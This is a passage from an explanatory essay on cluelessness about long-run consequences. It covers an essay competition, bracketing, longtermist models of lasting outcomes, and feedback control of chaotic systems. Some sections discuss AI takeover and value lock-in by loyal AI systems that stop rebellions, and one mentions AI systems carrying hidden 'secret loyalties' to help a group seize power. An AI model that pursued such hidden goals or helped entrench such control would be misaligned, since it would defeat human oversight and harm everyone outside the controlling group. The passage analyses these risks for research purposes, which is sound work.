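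DiGiovanni applies the method to research on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. In one of his examples, the research lowers the chance that a rogue AI takes permanent control by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of lasting rule by benevolent humans by 1 point, of lasting rule by malevolent humans by 0.1, and of all other outcomes by 0.9. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the value of the research is

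(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the total falls to −0.0122. DiGiovanni calls his figures wild guesses and says we have no good way to choose among them. Many people would reject the second set because it makes a future under a rogue AI more valuable than one under benevolent humans. Ruling that out narrows the interval, but DiGiovanni also gives examples in which the sign changes because the research itself makes a takeover more likely.

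### The essay competition of 2026

In June 2026, *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited people to criticize DiGiovanni's argument, offering $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for a solution to the problem or a decisive critique. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the entries in August. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that there were 76 essays and that the judges did not award the larger prize because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is only modest evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges. The others were the philosopher Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who has written about cluelessness with DiGiovanni.

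Elliott Thornley won first prize with an argument about having more than two options. Suppose someone is so clueless about a claim, X, that reasonable probabilities for it range from below 1% to above 99%. They can take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. Their fourth option is to flip a fair coin and take the first bet on heads and the second on tails. The table gives the expected number of lives saved under three of the reasonable probabilities.

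| Option | X is 0.5% likely | X is 50% likely | X is 99.5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Saving one life for certain is never the best option, but neither bet beats it on every probability. Under the normative premise, nobody would therefore be justified in preferring either bet to saving the one life. Thornley thinks choosing to save the one life would plainly be wrong, and concludes that the premise is false.

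Flipping the coin is also better for a reason that doesn't depend on this intuition. It saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X, so it is better than saving the single life even under the maximality rule. Thornley cites a general result behind this. Under standard assumptions, an act that isn't best on any reasonable probability function is worse than some lottery over the other acts. If there are such acts in real life, DiGiovanni's conclusion is false, because some acts are better than others.

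It is hard to identify acts that reflection could never show to be best or joint best. Thornley argued that $5 is never the best amount to donate to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, because no amount of reflection could convince someone that it was better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader pointed out that $5 might be exactly as good as those amounts, in which case it could still be joint best, and Thornley conceded that comparing an act with its neighbors is not a reliable test. The alternative is to ask directly whether reflection could ever show an act to be best or joint best among all the acts available, which Thornley admits is much harder to answer.

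Clifton calls the argument neat but doubts that it gives much guidance. Thornley would allow any act that is uniquely best on some reasonable probability function, including the one people would use if forced to name numbers. But such an act may be terrible on another function. For example, Clifton says that staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and disastrous on another that favors campaigning for a pause in AI development. He also finds it odd to prefer the coin flip, because once the coin has landed, the person who flipped it no longer prefers the chosen bet to saving the single life. Thornley's essay does show that incomparability between pairs of acts doesn't make every choice acceptable. If X were the claim that new laboratories make the race safer, the argument would count against saving the single life but leave the foundation free either to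 open a laboratory or to campaign against new ones.

### Degrees of justification

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, argues against the maximality rule in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026). He imagines an act with an expected value of [−ε, 1,000,000], where ε is as small as you like. The rule does not rank this act against doing nothing, because a single probability function makes it very slightly harmful. If a little more evidence then raises the lower end to +ε, the act becomes strictly better than doing nothing. Vinding finds it implausible that one probability function should be enough to prevent a ranking, and that a little more evidence should settle the matter when far stronger earlier evidence did not.

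His alternative is to let one act be better than another to some degree. For an interval from a to b with zero inside it, one simple measure is

D = (a + b) / (b − a)

D is 1 if the whole interval is above zero and −1 if the whole interval is below. For the laboratory at [−3, +5], D is 2/8, or 0.25. The donor's gift raises it to 4/8, or 0.5, so the gift now makes a difference.

To compare two acts, Vinding takes the difference between the midpoints of their intervals and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. Clifton objected that this lets an irrelevant event reverse the ranking. Vinding gave an example with four probability functions, in which the background event happens whichever act one chooses.

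| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A ranks above B if we consider only the acts, but below B if we include the background, even though the background is the same for both. Vinding replied that this may be acceptable if the comparison is about our expectations for the total outcome, and that the maximality rule has worse implications. He offered the formula only as an illustration and thinks there may be better ones. Mogensen agreed that the objections to the maximality rule are important but was unsure what a degree of preference would mean, since whether to prefer one act to another looks like a yes-or-no question.

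DiGiovanni had some sympathy with the criticism of maximality but worried that the ends of the interval are themselves hopelessly vague. If the foundation can't say whether the laboratory's lower end is −3 or −6, D could be 0.25 or −0.09, and its sign is again indeterminate. Vinding answered that using degrees would still leave far fewer cases undecided than the maximality rule does. He proposed pursuing the strategies with the best support, such as research to improve our estimates and building up money and talent for later use. DiGiovanni replied that these strategies also have large unintended effects that we understand only coarsely. Vinding seems right that the maximality rule discards information, but a foundation can use that information only if it has some idea where its intervals end.

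### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Another response, called bracketing, is to ignore the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. If donating to a malaria charity clearly saves lives now and nobody can say what it does to the distant future, perhaps we should donate because of the lives. DiGiovanni objected that the verdict depends on how we group the effects. We could just as well single out one distant effect, such as a slightly higher risk of human extinction, say that we are clueless about everything else, and conclude that the donation is bad.

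The other second-place essay, *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), proposes grouping effects by the people they happen to. For each person, we ask whether one act is better for them on every reasonable probability function, considering all its effects on them. We set aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear and add up the interests of those who are left.

A case from a 2025 paper by Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé shows the weakness of this method. It involves three people and two possible states of the world, and the probability of either state could be anything from 0 to 1.

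| | Welfare in state 1 (persons 1, 2, 3) | Welfare in state 2 (persons 1, 2, 3) | Total in either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Act B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

Act A is better for person 1 in both states. For person 2, A is better only if state 1 has a probability above 2/3, and for person 3 only if it has a probability below 1/3, so neither act is clearly better for either of them. Person-centered bracketing therefore ignores persons 2 and 3 and recommends A, even though B produces more total welfare in both states. The 2025 paper rejects the method for this reason and favors a version that looks at the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so this version recommends B.

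Impartial Partially accepts the result. On this account, our reasons to help come from individual people, and only person 1 has a definite complaint about either choice. That seems a serious drawback for someone who wants to do as much good as possible, since they know in advance that B will do more.

Mogensen praised the essay's clarity but argued that the result depends on how we identify people. If we invent a name for whoever would receive 20 under B, A is certain to be worse for that person. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards person-centered bracketing, but he doubted this approach would give much guidance. He reasoned that a malaria donation is probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the balance is unclear.

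Bracketing also helps least in the cases that matter here. A foundation opens a laboratory because of how it might affect the race, and the foundation is clueless about those effects. If it sets them aside, all that remains to consider is the salaries and the rent. At best, bracketing would give the foundation a reason to spend its money on something else, such as bed nets.

### Does a best guess beat chance?

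In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) also compares malaria nets with donations to Make-A-Wish. On his approach, we can have a best guess about the long-run consequences even if further thought would easily change it. He points out that people's snap judgments about complicated political questions do better than chance. If our judgments about long-run consequences are even slightly better than chance, it seems we should follow them.

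The arithmetic supports his argument if we know how accurate the guesses are. Suppose an intervention is worth either +100 or −100 and our guesses are right 51% of the time. Following the guess is then worth 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100, or 2. But if we know only that our accuracy is between 48% and 55%, following the guess is worth between −4 and +10, so the foundation still can't tell whether to expect good or harm from following it.

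DiGiovanni thinks that this is our situation. Forecasters can measure their accuracy because they find out whether a war ended when they said it would, but nobody has ever found out whether an intervention improved the whole future. DiGiovanni also thinks that our guesses could be worse than chance, because the considerations that occur to us are not a fair sample. People may notice the possibilities they find interesting, or those their friends talk about, and these habits could mislead us systematically in a direction we can't identify. Lewis's reply therefore works where there is a record of success on similar questions, and weakens as questions become less like any that people have answered before.

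*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares worries about cluelessness with radical skepticism, the view that we cannot know even that the external world exists. If we had to give up every belief we couldn't prove to a skeptic, we would have almost none left. The comparison doesn't damage DiGiovanni's position, because he doesn't demand proof or doubt everything equally. He allows intuitions in general and accepts that we can make everyday decisions. His doubts grow when we know less about the mechanisms and have less of a record of success, whereas a skeptic's doubts don't depend on either.

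### Is anything lost by acting as before?

In a comment on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness*, one reader argued that the problem is irrelevant in practice. If we can't compare the consequences of our acts, the reader said, no other act is better than the one we had already planned, so we may as well go ahead.

This is right, since incomparability doesn't favor doing nothing. But it doesn't favor the old plan either, and other values may count against that plan. Suppose an engineer is about to leave a sick parent and move to another continent to work on AI safety, purely to benefit the distant future. If that reason turns out to favor neither moving nor staying, the engineer no longer has anything as weighty to set against the parent's needs, and moving would still mean leaving the parent.

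In a more careful version, we are uncertain whether we are clueless, so perhaps we should act on the chance that we can compare our acts after all. Suppose the foundation gives 90% weight to the interval [−3, +5] and 10% to the possibility that the laboratory is worth exactly +2. The weighted total runs from 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 2 to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2, which is [−2.5, +4.7] and still includes zero. A much larger possible gain could make the whole interval positive, but then the foundation would need a reason to think that the gain was large and the corresponding loss was not. DiGiovanni is less sure what to say when the uncertainty is about whether imprecise probabilities are the right approach.

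### A simulation of clueless agents

People debating whether precise guesses lead to better decisions had ended up trading intuitions, so one entrant tried to test the question. Dan Pandori's *The Learning Trap* (2026) reports three simulations. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, designed them and wrote the essay, and Pandori reproduced the results.

In the first, an agent could choose one of ten interventions of unknown value, about half of them harmful, or a safe option worth nothing. Each time it tried an intervention, it received a noisy measurement of its value. Each of the 300 runs had 500 steps. One agent used precise probabilities. Two others shared the same wide range of starting probabilities but handled incomparability differently. The cautious one chose an intervention only if even its most pessimistic estimate of the value was above zero, while the free one picked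 at random among all the options that no other option clearly beat.

The precise agent earned about 661 on average and the free agent about 670, a difference small enough to be chance. The cautious agent earned nothing because it never tried an intervention, so it learned nothing and its estimates stayed too wide for it to act. The free agent began with 11 options that it couldn't rule out, had fewer than two on average by step 100, and ended with one. Being unable to compare options barely reduced its earnings, because it kept learning.

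The second simulation removed the feedback. An agent had to choose once between two acts with equal and opposite values, and its evidence favored neither. Over 200,000 trials, following a best guess scored an average of 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002, no better than tossing a coin. *The Learning Trap* concedes that DiGiovanni is right about choices like this. The result is unsurprising because the guesses in the simulation had no connection with the truth. Lewis would deny that this is true of our guesses.

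In the third simulation, an agent could stay in a familiar field worth 1 per step or explore an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar field would either be worth 2 per step or do a one-time harm of 50, after which the agent would return to the familiar field. Entering revealed which it was. With 500 steps to go, exploring is the better policy if the chance of a good result is above about 9%. An agent who can only place that chance between 15% and 90% should therefore explore. The maximality rule gives the same result, because exploring has the higher expected value throughout that range.

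DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction. If impartial reasons run out, the cautious agent has no more support than the others, and people can choose on other grounds. He also argued that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could reverse the sign of an act, whereas the simulated explorer learns everything it needs on its first visit. We also don't know how many steps we have left.

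This last point matters a lot in a race, which could end before anyone has used what they learned. Exploring is worthwhile only if the chance of a good result is above 34% with 100 steps left, or above 84% with ten steps left. An agent whose probabilities for a good result range from 15% to 90% could not rank exploring against staying at home in either case, because both thresholds fall within that range.

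## Third view: lasting outcomes give some interventions a stable sign

Friederich reports that Greaves responds to complex cluelessness by recommending that we choose actions from the start for their effects on the very distant future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends the view behind this advice, longtermism, which holds that what we should do now depends mainly on such effects.

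Greaves and MacAskill take seriously a doubt they call the washing-out hypothesis. The expected difference between two acts may shrink as we look further ahead, until only the near-term effects matter. For example, the expected effects of helping someone across the road soon fade, even though the actual effects never do. Greaves and MacAskill accept that many decisions are like this.

They see an exception when the world might soon enter a lasting state, meaning one that tends to persist for a very long time once it begins. There must be at least two such states that differ in value, and the world must not yet be in any of them. If we can act now to make a better one more likely, the benefit will not fade over time.

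### A ball and two valleys

Suppose a ball sits on a ridge between two deep valleys in a gusty wind. A slight push to the east raises its chance of ending up in the eastern valley from 50% to 51%. Once the ball has rolled down, the gusts still shake it but almost never lift it back over the ridge, so a thousand years later the chance of finding it in the eastern valley is still about 51%.

The direction of the push has a lasting effect on where the ball ends up only in the landscape with two valleys. If there were one valley, the ball would settle at the bottom with or without the push. On open ground with no valleys, the wind could eventually carry the ball anywhere, so knowing the direction of the push would not help us find it.

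Predicting whether an intervention's long-run effect is good or bad doesn't always require a thousand-year forecast. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the world could enter some lasting states quite soon, for example through a nuclear war. In that case, the forecast needs to extend only as far as the war.

This lets defenders of the third view answer the second. Suppose a safety law's effects on everything except human extinction are worth between −3 and +5, the same range as the laboratory. Suppose the law also lowers the chance of extinction by between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, and survival is worth 10,000 on the same scale. The lower risk is then worth between 10 and 30, and the law as a whole between 7 and 35. The law is good on every reasonable estimate, even though most of its other effects are as uncertain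 as before.

Extinction is the clearest example of a lasting state, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many future lives various projects would save in expectation for each $100 spent. Their main estimate of the number of people still to come is 10²⁴, which allows for some chance that people or conscious machines will settle other planets. Their most cautious figure, 10¹⁴, corresponds to 10 billion people per century on Earth for a million years.

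| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10¹⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| NASA's asteroid survey up to 2012 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |

The survey cost $71 million and found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an asteroid ten kilometers across would have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, and that a warning would let people reduce that chance by a twentieth. On the most cautious estimate of how many people will live in the future, neither of the two projects still open to donors beats bed nets, so the case for them depends on that number being very large.

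### Why our time might be special

Friederich points out that it is hard to think of anything an Ice Age hunter-gatherer could have done to improve the lives of people thousands of years later, and then gives two hypotheses under which our own position would be different.

The precipice hypothesis is that the risk of human extinction is now much higher than it has ever been. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued for this, citing dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. The lock-in hypothesis is that AI or another technology will, within decades or centuries, fix the values that govern civilization for millions or even billions of years. Friederich doesn't try to establish either hypothesis, but he thinks a focus on the distant future is at least defensible if either is true.

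Preventing a catastrophe has a lasting effect only if the risk of extinction falls afterwards, however high that risk is now. The astronomer Martin Rees once put the chance that humanity would not survive the century at 50%, or about 0.7% a year. If that rate continued indefinitely, humanity could expect to last only about another 145 years, and preventing one catastrophe would leave people exposed to the next.

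### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney works out how much depends on this kind of risk by considering attempts to put the world into a good state that it would otherwise have missed. For such an attempt to have great long-run value, the state must be significantly better than the alternative, someone must be able to make it more likely, and it must tend to persist. The alternative must also persist, or the world would soon have reached the good state anyway. For example, if a law would have passed five years later without a campaign, the campaign gains only five years.

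In the model, events that undo the difference occur at random at an average rate of r per year. Such an event might destroy the good state, or bring it about in a world that had missed it. The chance that no such event has happened by year t is e^(−rt). If the good state is worth v more per year than the alternative, the expected benefit over all time is

∫ v e^(−rt) dt = v/r

When r is 0.001, the total is worth 1,000 years of the benefit. When r is 0.000001, it is worth a million years.

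Tarsney applies this to a donor with $1 million. The money would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life, if spent on public health in poor countries. The donor could instead fund research that makes human extinction less likely. To keep his estimate of the research's effect low, Tarsney supposes that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for the next thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of lasting that long by one percentage point. The donor's money buys two trillionths of that effort, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

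If people stay on Earth and continue to have about 6 billion years of healthy life every year, the research is worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion, or 0.00012 healthy years, for each year the difference lasts. To match the health programs, the difference would have to last more than 80 million years on average.

Growth makes the benefit depend much more on how long a difference lasts. If people spread to other stars in all directions at a steady speed, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. The benefit depends on the integral of t³e^(−rt), which is 6/r⁴, so a difference that lasts ten times as long is worth roughly 10,000 times as much. The gain is smaller once settlers have filled the Milky Way and stars become scarcer. Tarsney assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, starting in a thousand years, and that each star supports 300 million people. The table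 gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programs.

| r per year | Average time until the difference is undone | Value if people stay on Earth | Value if people settle other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
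| 0.00000001 | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With space settlement, the research is the better choice if r is below about 0.000135 a year, meaning that the difference lasts at least 7,400 years on average. Tarsney considers this plausible but far from obvious. The result is also sensitive to his other assumptions. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion and the Solar System came to support a hundred times as much value as it does today, the research would be the better choice even without settlement of other stars, as long as the difference lasted about 170 years.

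Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty helps the longtermist case. Suppose there is only one chance in a thousand that people will settle other stars, and one in a thousand that r would then be a millionth or less. There is a one in a million chance that both are true, but if they are, the research is worth 47 million times as much as the health programs, so its expected value is at least 47 times theirs. Tarsney is uneasy about this because almost all of the value comes from scenarios that the donor thinks very unlikely, and the donation has only a tiny chance of making a difference. Many people suspect that expected value is a bad guide when it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical value, a worry that philosophers call fanaticism.

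The model also favors some aims over others. Tarsney thinks changes to laws and values probably have a higher r than changes to extinction risk, because later generations can more easily undo them or achieve them without our help. This matters for technological races, where many interventions are laws and agreements. A treaty that lasts 50 years might be excellent, but its value would not come from very long-lasting effects unless it also affected whether humanity survived those 50 years.

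A state can also persist without remaining good. Tarsney imagines a civilization that survives for millions of years while its institutions shift between good and terrible, so that ensuring its survival has an expected value close to zero. He doubts that the value would be so close to zero, because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly. This reply is fair given the precise probabilities Tarsney uses throughout, but the second view does not require an exact balance.

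### Could AI make values last?

No government has lasted even a few thousand years unchanged, so the lock-in hypothesis requires a break with history. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could cause one. They say a feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply.

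The argument starts with memory. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology, but a digital mind could store a founder's values in great detail and answer such questions indefinitely. Keeping several copies protects the record against errors. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of a certain error, the chance that most of them have it is about 0.03%, and adding more copies reduces it rapidly.

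An institution run by such minds would also have to remain faithful to its goals. AI systems might change their values as they learn, so Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting an unaltered original to judge each important decision. Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. If it already dominated the world and had loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, it could watch for rebellions and stop them easily. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

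They think the arguments about memory and defense are solid but are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful, partly because nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend. However, a lasting state could arise even if this problem is never solved. If people keep building more capable systems anyway, those systems could end up in permanent control.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that lasting outcomes are not just feasible but fairly likely within our lifetimes. Rulers might stop dying of old age, and might design the next generation to share their values. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how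 good the future might be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

He also argues that a regime doesn't need all the necessary technology at the start. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Suppose each stage has a 90% chance of success. The regime would then have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which cover about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of surviving twenty, which cover about 10 million. If it instead faced a 10% risk every decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be less than one in 30,000. The argument depends on whether each stage makes the next one longer, and history offers few examples of regimes that managed this more than once or twice.

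MacAskill answers such doubts by arguing that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval. A roulette ball moves wildly while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. Rulers have lost power because they died, made mistakes, faced new inventions or lost wars, and advanced technology could remove all these causes. But some of these causes may have mattered less than he supposes. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging. They also concede that most people might refuse to build an institution they could not later change, or might come to agree about what is good after enough thought. In that case, it would matter less who won a race to build advanced AI.

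MacAskill also questions whether extinction is as special as longtermists often assume. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these civilizations would on average be as good as ours, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears.

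The same reasoning applies to a takeover by AI, which would probably leave a growing civilization of machines. Calling that outcome bad for the distant future means judging that the machines' civilization would be worse than one under human control. This is harder than comparing a civilization with an empty planet, because it requires comparing two kinds of civilization over millions of years. Many people would still make the judgment with confidence.

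### Historical evidence on persistence

Economists have found apparent traces of centuries-old events in modern data. A well-known example is Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, Spanish rulers forced communities in parts of Peru and Bolivia to send some of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared Peruvian districts on either side of the boundary of the forced-labor area. Households inside the boundary consume about 25% less today, and stunted growth among children there is about 6 percentage points more common.

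Many other studies compare places across whole countries or continents. The economist Morgan Kelly doubts a large number of them because neighboring places resemble each other in climate, soil, religion and much else. A hundred villages in one valley may therefore provide little more information than a handful, although the usual statistical tests treat each as separate evidence. Wealth and exposure to some historical event may also both happen to increase from south to north, and so appear connected when neither affects the other.

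This can make results look far more certain than they are. Researchers often report a t statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, and usually call a result significant if its t statistic exceeds about 2. Kelly's slides for *Understanding persistence* (2020) list 25 studies, of which 14 report a t statistic above 3.3 and six report one above 5.1. By the usual calculation, a t statistic of 5.1 would arise by chance about once in ten million tries.

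In an earlier test, *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) replaced the historical variable in 27 leading studies with random numbers, generated so that nearby places had similar values. In most cases, the random numbers fitted the modern data better than the real history did. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* then applied three basic checks for geographical trends to the 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) likewise suggests that false correlations between neighboring places may explain the unusually large t statistics in this literature.

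History may still have lasting effects despite these criticisms. Comparing districts close to a boundary, as Dell does, gives some protection against broad geographical trends. But even a sound result gives the third view limited support. An effect that is still visible two centuries after its cause ended is impressive by historical standards, but Tarsney's donor needs one that lasts 7,400 years. Economists also look for effects that have survived, so we can't infer from their successes what share of past interventions left any trace.

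Persistence is also different from predictability. David Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism*, which Harris summarizes, treats them as separate obstacles: our actions may have no persistent effects, or they may have persistent effects that we cannot predict. Dell traces the poverty of the mining districts partly to their having had fewer large landowners, and today the districts have poorer connections to the road network. An official in 1573 who cared about the poor might well have expected them to benefit from having fewer large landowners, and would then have been wrong about the sign of a lasting effect.

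Tarsney finds it hard to name anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their actions over centuries, apart perhaps from the founders of some dynasties and family fortunes. MacAskill suggests the framers of the US Constitution, whose liberal values have survived in recognizable form for about 250 years. The framers wanted those values to last, so their success is encouraging, but it is one case among a great many attempts.

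### Which actions make the better state likelier?

The effect of opening a laboratory is harder to see than the direction of a push on a ball. Even if the foundation is sure that extinction would last forever, it can't easily tell whether the laboratory would make extinction more or less likely.

Tarsney's model does not address this difficulty. He assumes that the disagreement between longtermists and their critics is not about harmful side effects, and he calculates the effect of a donation in a way that can only give a positive number. He admits that the effect could be smaller than his estimate if the world is so chaotic that we can hardly predict what our interventions will do over decades. But a smaller effect would still be positive, and the second view raises the possibility that the effect is negative.

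Friederich gives several examples of how that could happen. Countries that cut their nuclear arsenals might make war more likely, because a country with few weapons may be unable to retaliate and so be a more tempting target. Scientists who make pathogens more dangerous to prepare for pandemics could cause an outbreak. Drawing attention to a neglected danger can give ideas to people who want to do harm. And a company that develops advanced AI to stay ahead of less careful rivals may cause it to arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. This last example closely resembles the case of the foundation's laboratory.

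The asteroid survey avoids most of these problems. The steps from telescope to warning are few and well understood, and asteroids do not respond to being observed. Rivals in a race do respond to each other, so the clear sign of the survey's effect is little evidence about the sign of the laboratory's. Greaves and Tarsney draw a related distinction in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is true.

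Proposals for preventing a bad lock-in are newer still. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that the case for such work depends on the concrete actions available, and that he has not vetted his own suggestions deeply. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, which are hidden goals of helping some person or group seize power, and notes that there has been little empirical work on this threat. Audits seem less likely to speed up a race than a new laboratory would, though a government that controlled the audits might gain power itself.

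Suppose the safety law could do anything from raising the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps by driving research to a less careful country, to lowering it by 0.3 points. If survival is worth 10,000, the effect on extinction is worth between −10 and +30. The law's other effects are worth between −3 and +5, so the law as a whole is worth between −13 and +35. If the foundation decides that survival is worth twice as much, the range widens to between −23 and +65, but the foundation still can't tell whether the law would help.

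## Fourth view: steering with feedback can replace long-range forecasts

The fourth view treats an intervention as a series of choices rather than the single choice assumed by the first three, so the foundation doesn't have to estimate its whole effect in advance. If the foundation can't tell whether a safety law would make extinction more or less likely, it could campaign for a modest version, watch for a few months to see whether research moves abroad, and then press lawmakers to strengthen, amend or repeal it. Engineers call this feedback control, and it requires forecasts that reach only as far as the next correction.

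### Controlling a chaotic system

Chaos makes long-range prediction hopeless, but it doesn't rule out steering. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to hold a chaotic system to a regular pattern with small pushes, even without knowing its equations. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. These are repeating patterns that the system would follow forever if it started exactly on one, but the slightest disturbance makes it drift away, just as a pencil balanced on its tip falls over. The method has five steps:

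1. Record the system's behavior and look for moments when it almost repeats itself, which reveal some of these orbits.
2. Choose the orbit that best serves the purpose.
3. Measure how quickly the system leaves that orbit, and how the orbit shifts when someone slightly adjusts a control, such as a valve.
4. Wait until the chaotic motion happens to bring the system close to the orbit.
5. Adjust the control just enough to send the system back towards the orbit, then measure again and repeat.

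In the logistic map with its constant set to 4, the value 0.75 maps to itself, which makes it the simplest kind of orbit. This orbit is unstable because a small gap from 0.75 roughly doubles at each step and switches sides. A run that reaches 0.76 goes on to 0.730, 0.789, 0.666, 0.890 and 0.391.

Now suppose a controller can change the constant slightly at each step. If x is a small distance d above 0.75 and the controller adds c to the constant, the next distance is about

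−2d + 0.1875c

This is zero if c is about 10.7d. When x is 0.76, the controller therefore raises the constant by 0.107 for one step, and x moves to 0.749. The next correction, about −0.01, brings x within 0.00001 of 0.75. After that, tiny corrections are enough to keep it there.

Small pushes have a price, which is waiting. A controller who can change the constant by at most 0.107 has to wait until x falls between 0.74 and 0.76, where an uncontrolled run spends about 1.5% of its time. If the largest push is a tenth of that size, the wait is about ten times as long. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for systems with two variables, in which the average wait is proportional to p^(−γ), where p is the largest allowed push and

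γ = 1 + ½ ln|λᵤ| / ln(1/|λₛ|)

Each step multiplies a gap by λᵤ in the unstable direction, where it grows, and by λₛ in the stable direction, where it shrinks. In the system tested, these are about −1.92 and 0.16, so γ is about 1.18, and cutting the largest push to a tenth makes the wait about 15 times as long. The simulations agreed well with the formula.

Ott's encyclopedia article *Controlling Chaos* (2006) lists successful experiments with lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue. The heart experiment shows how much timing matters. When a beat came late, the researchers triggered one with an electrical pulse. Lecture notes from Caltech, also called *Controlling Chaos* (2000), report that pulses timed by the method produced a regular heartbeat, while pulses at regular intervals did not.

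Even with feedback, a controller has to know which way an action will push the system, but over a shorter period. If the controller of the logistic map wrongly believed that raising the constant lowers x, each correction would roughly quadruple the gap instead of closing it. Similarly, the foundation would need to know whether a stricter law makes companies more careful over the next few months.

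Corrections also have to come often enough. Suppose the controller can measure x to within 0.001 and correct errors of up to 0.01. An error that doubles at each step grows from 0.001 to 0.008 in three steps and to 0.016 in four, so the controller must act at least every three steps. The formula for the predictability horizon, (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), gives this limit if Δ is the largest error the controller can correct.

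### The pinball argument

In 2023 AI Impacts used a simplified game of pinball to argue that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. The table has three round bumpers with a radius R of 2 cm and gaps L of 5 cm between them, and the aim is to keep the ball bouncing among them. A ball that is slightly off course hits a slightly different point on the curved bumper, leaves at a different angle and drifts further off course on the way to the next. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, or 5. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 244 million, to 2.4 cm, and the ball may miss the bumper.

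No player could aim a shot precisely enough to control it for longer than that. Heninger and Johnson, whose essay introduced the same investigation, concluded more broadly that intelligence becomes much less useful where it cannot produce better predictions.

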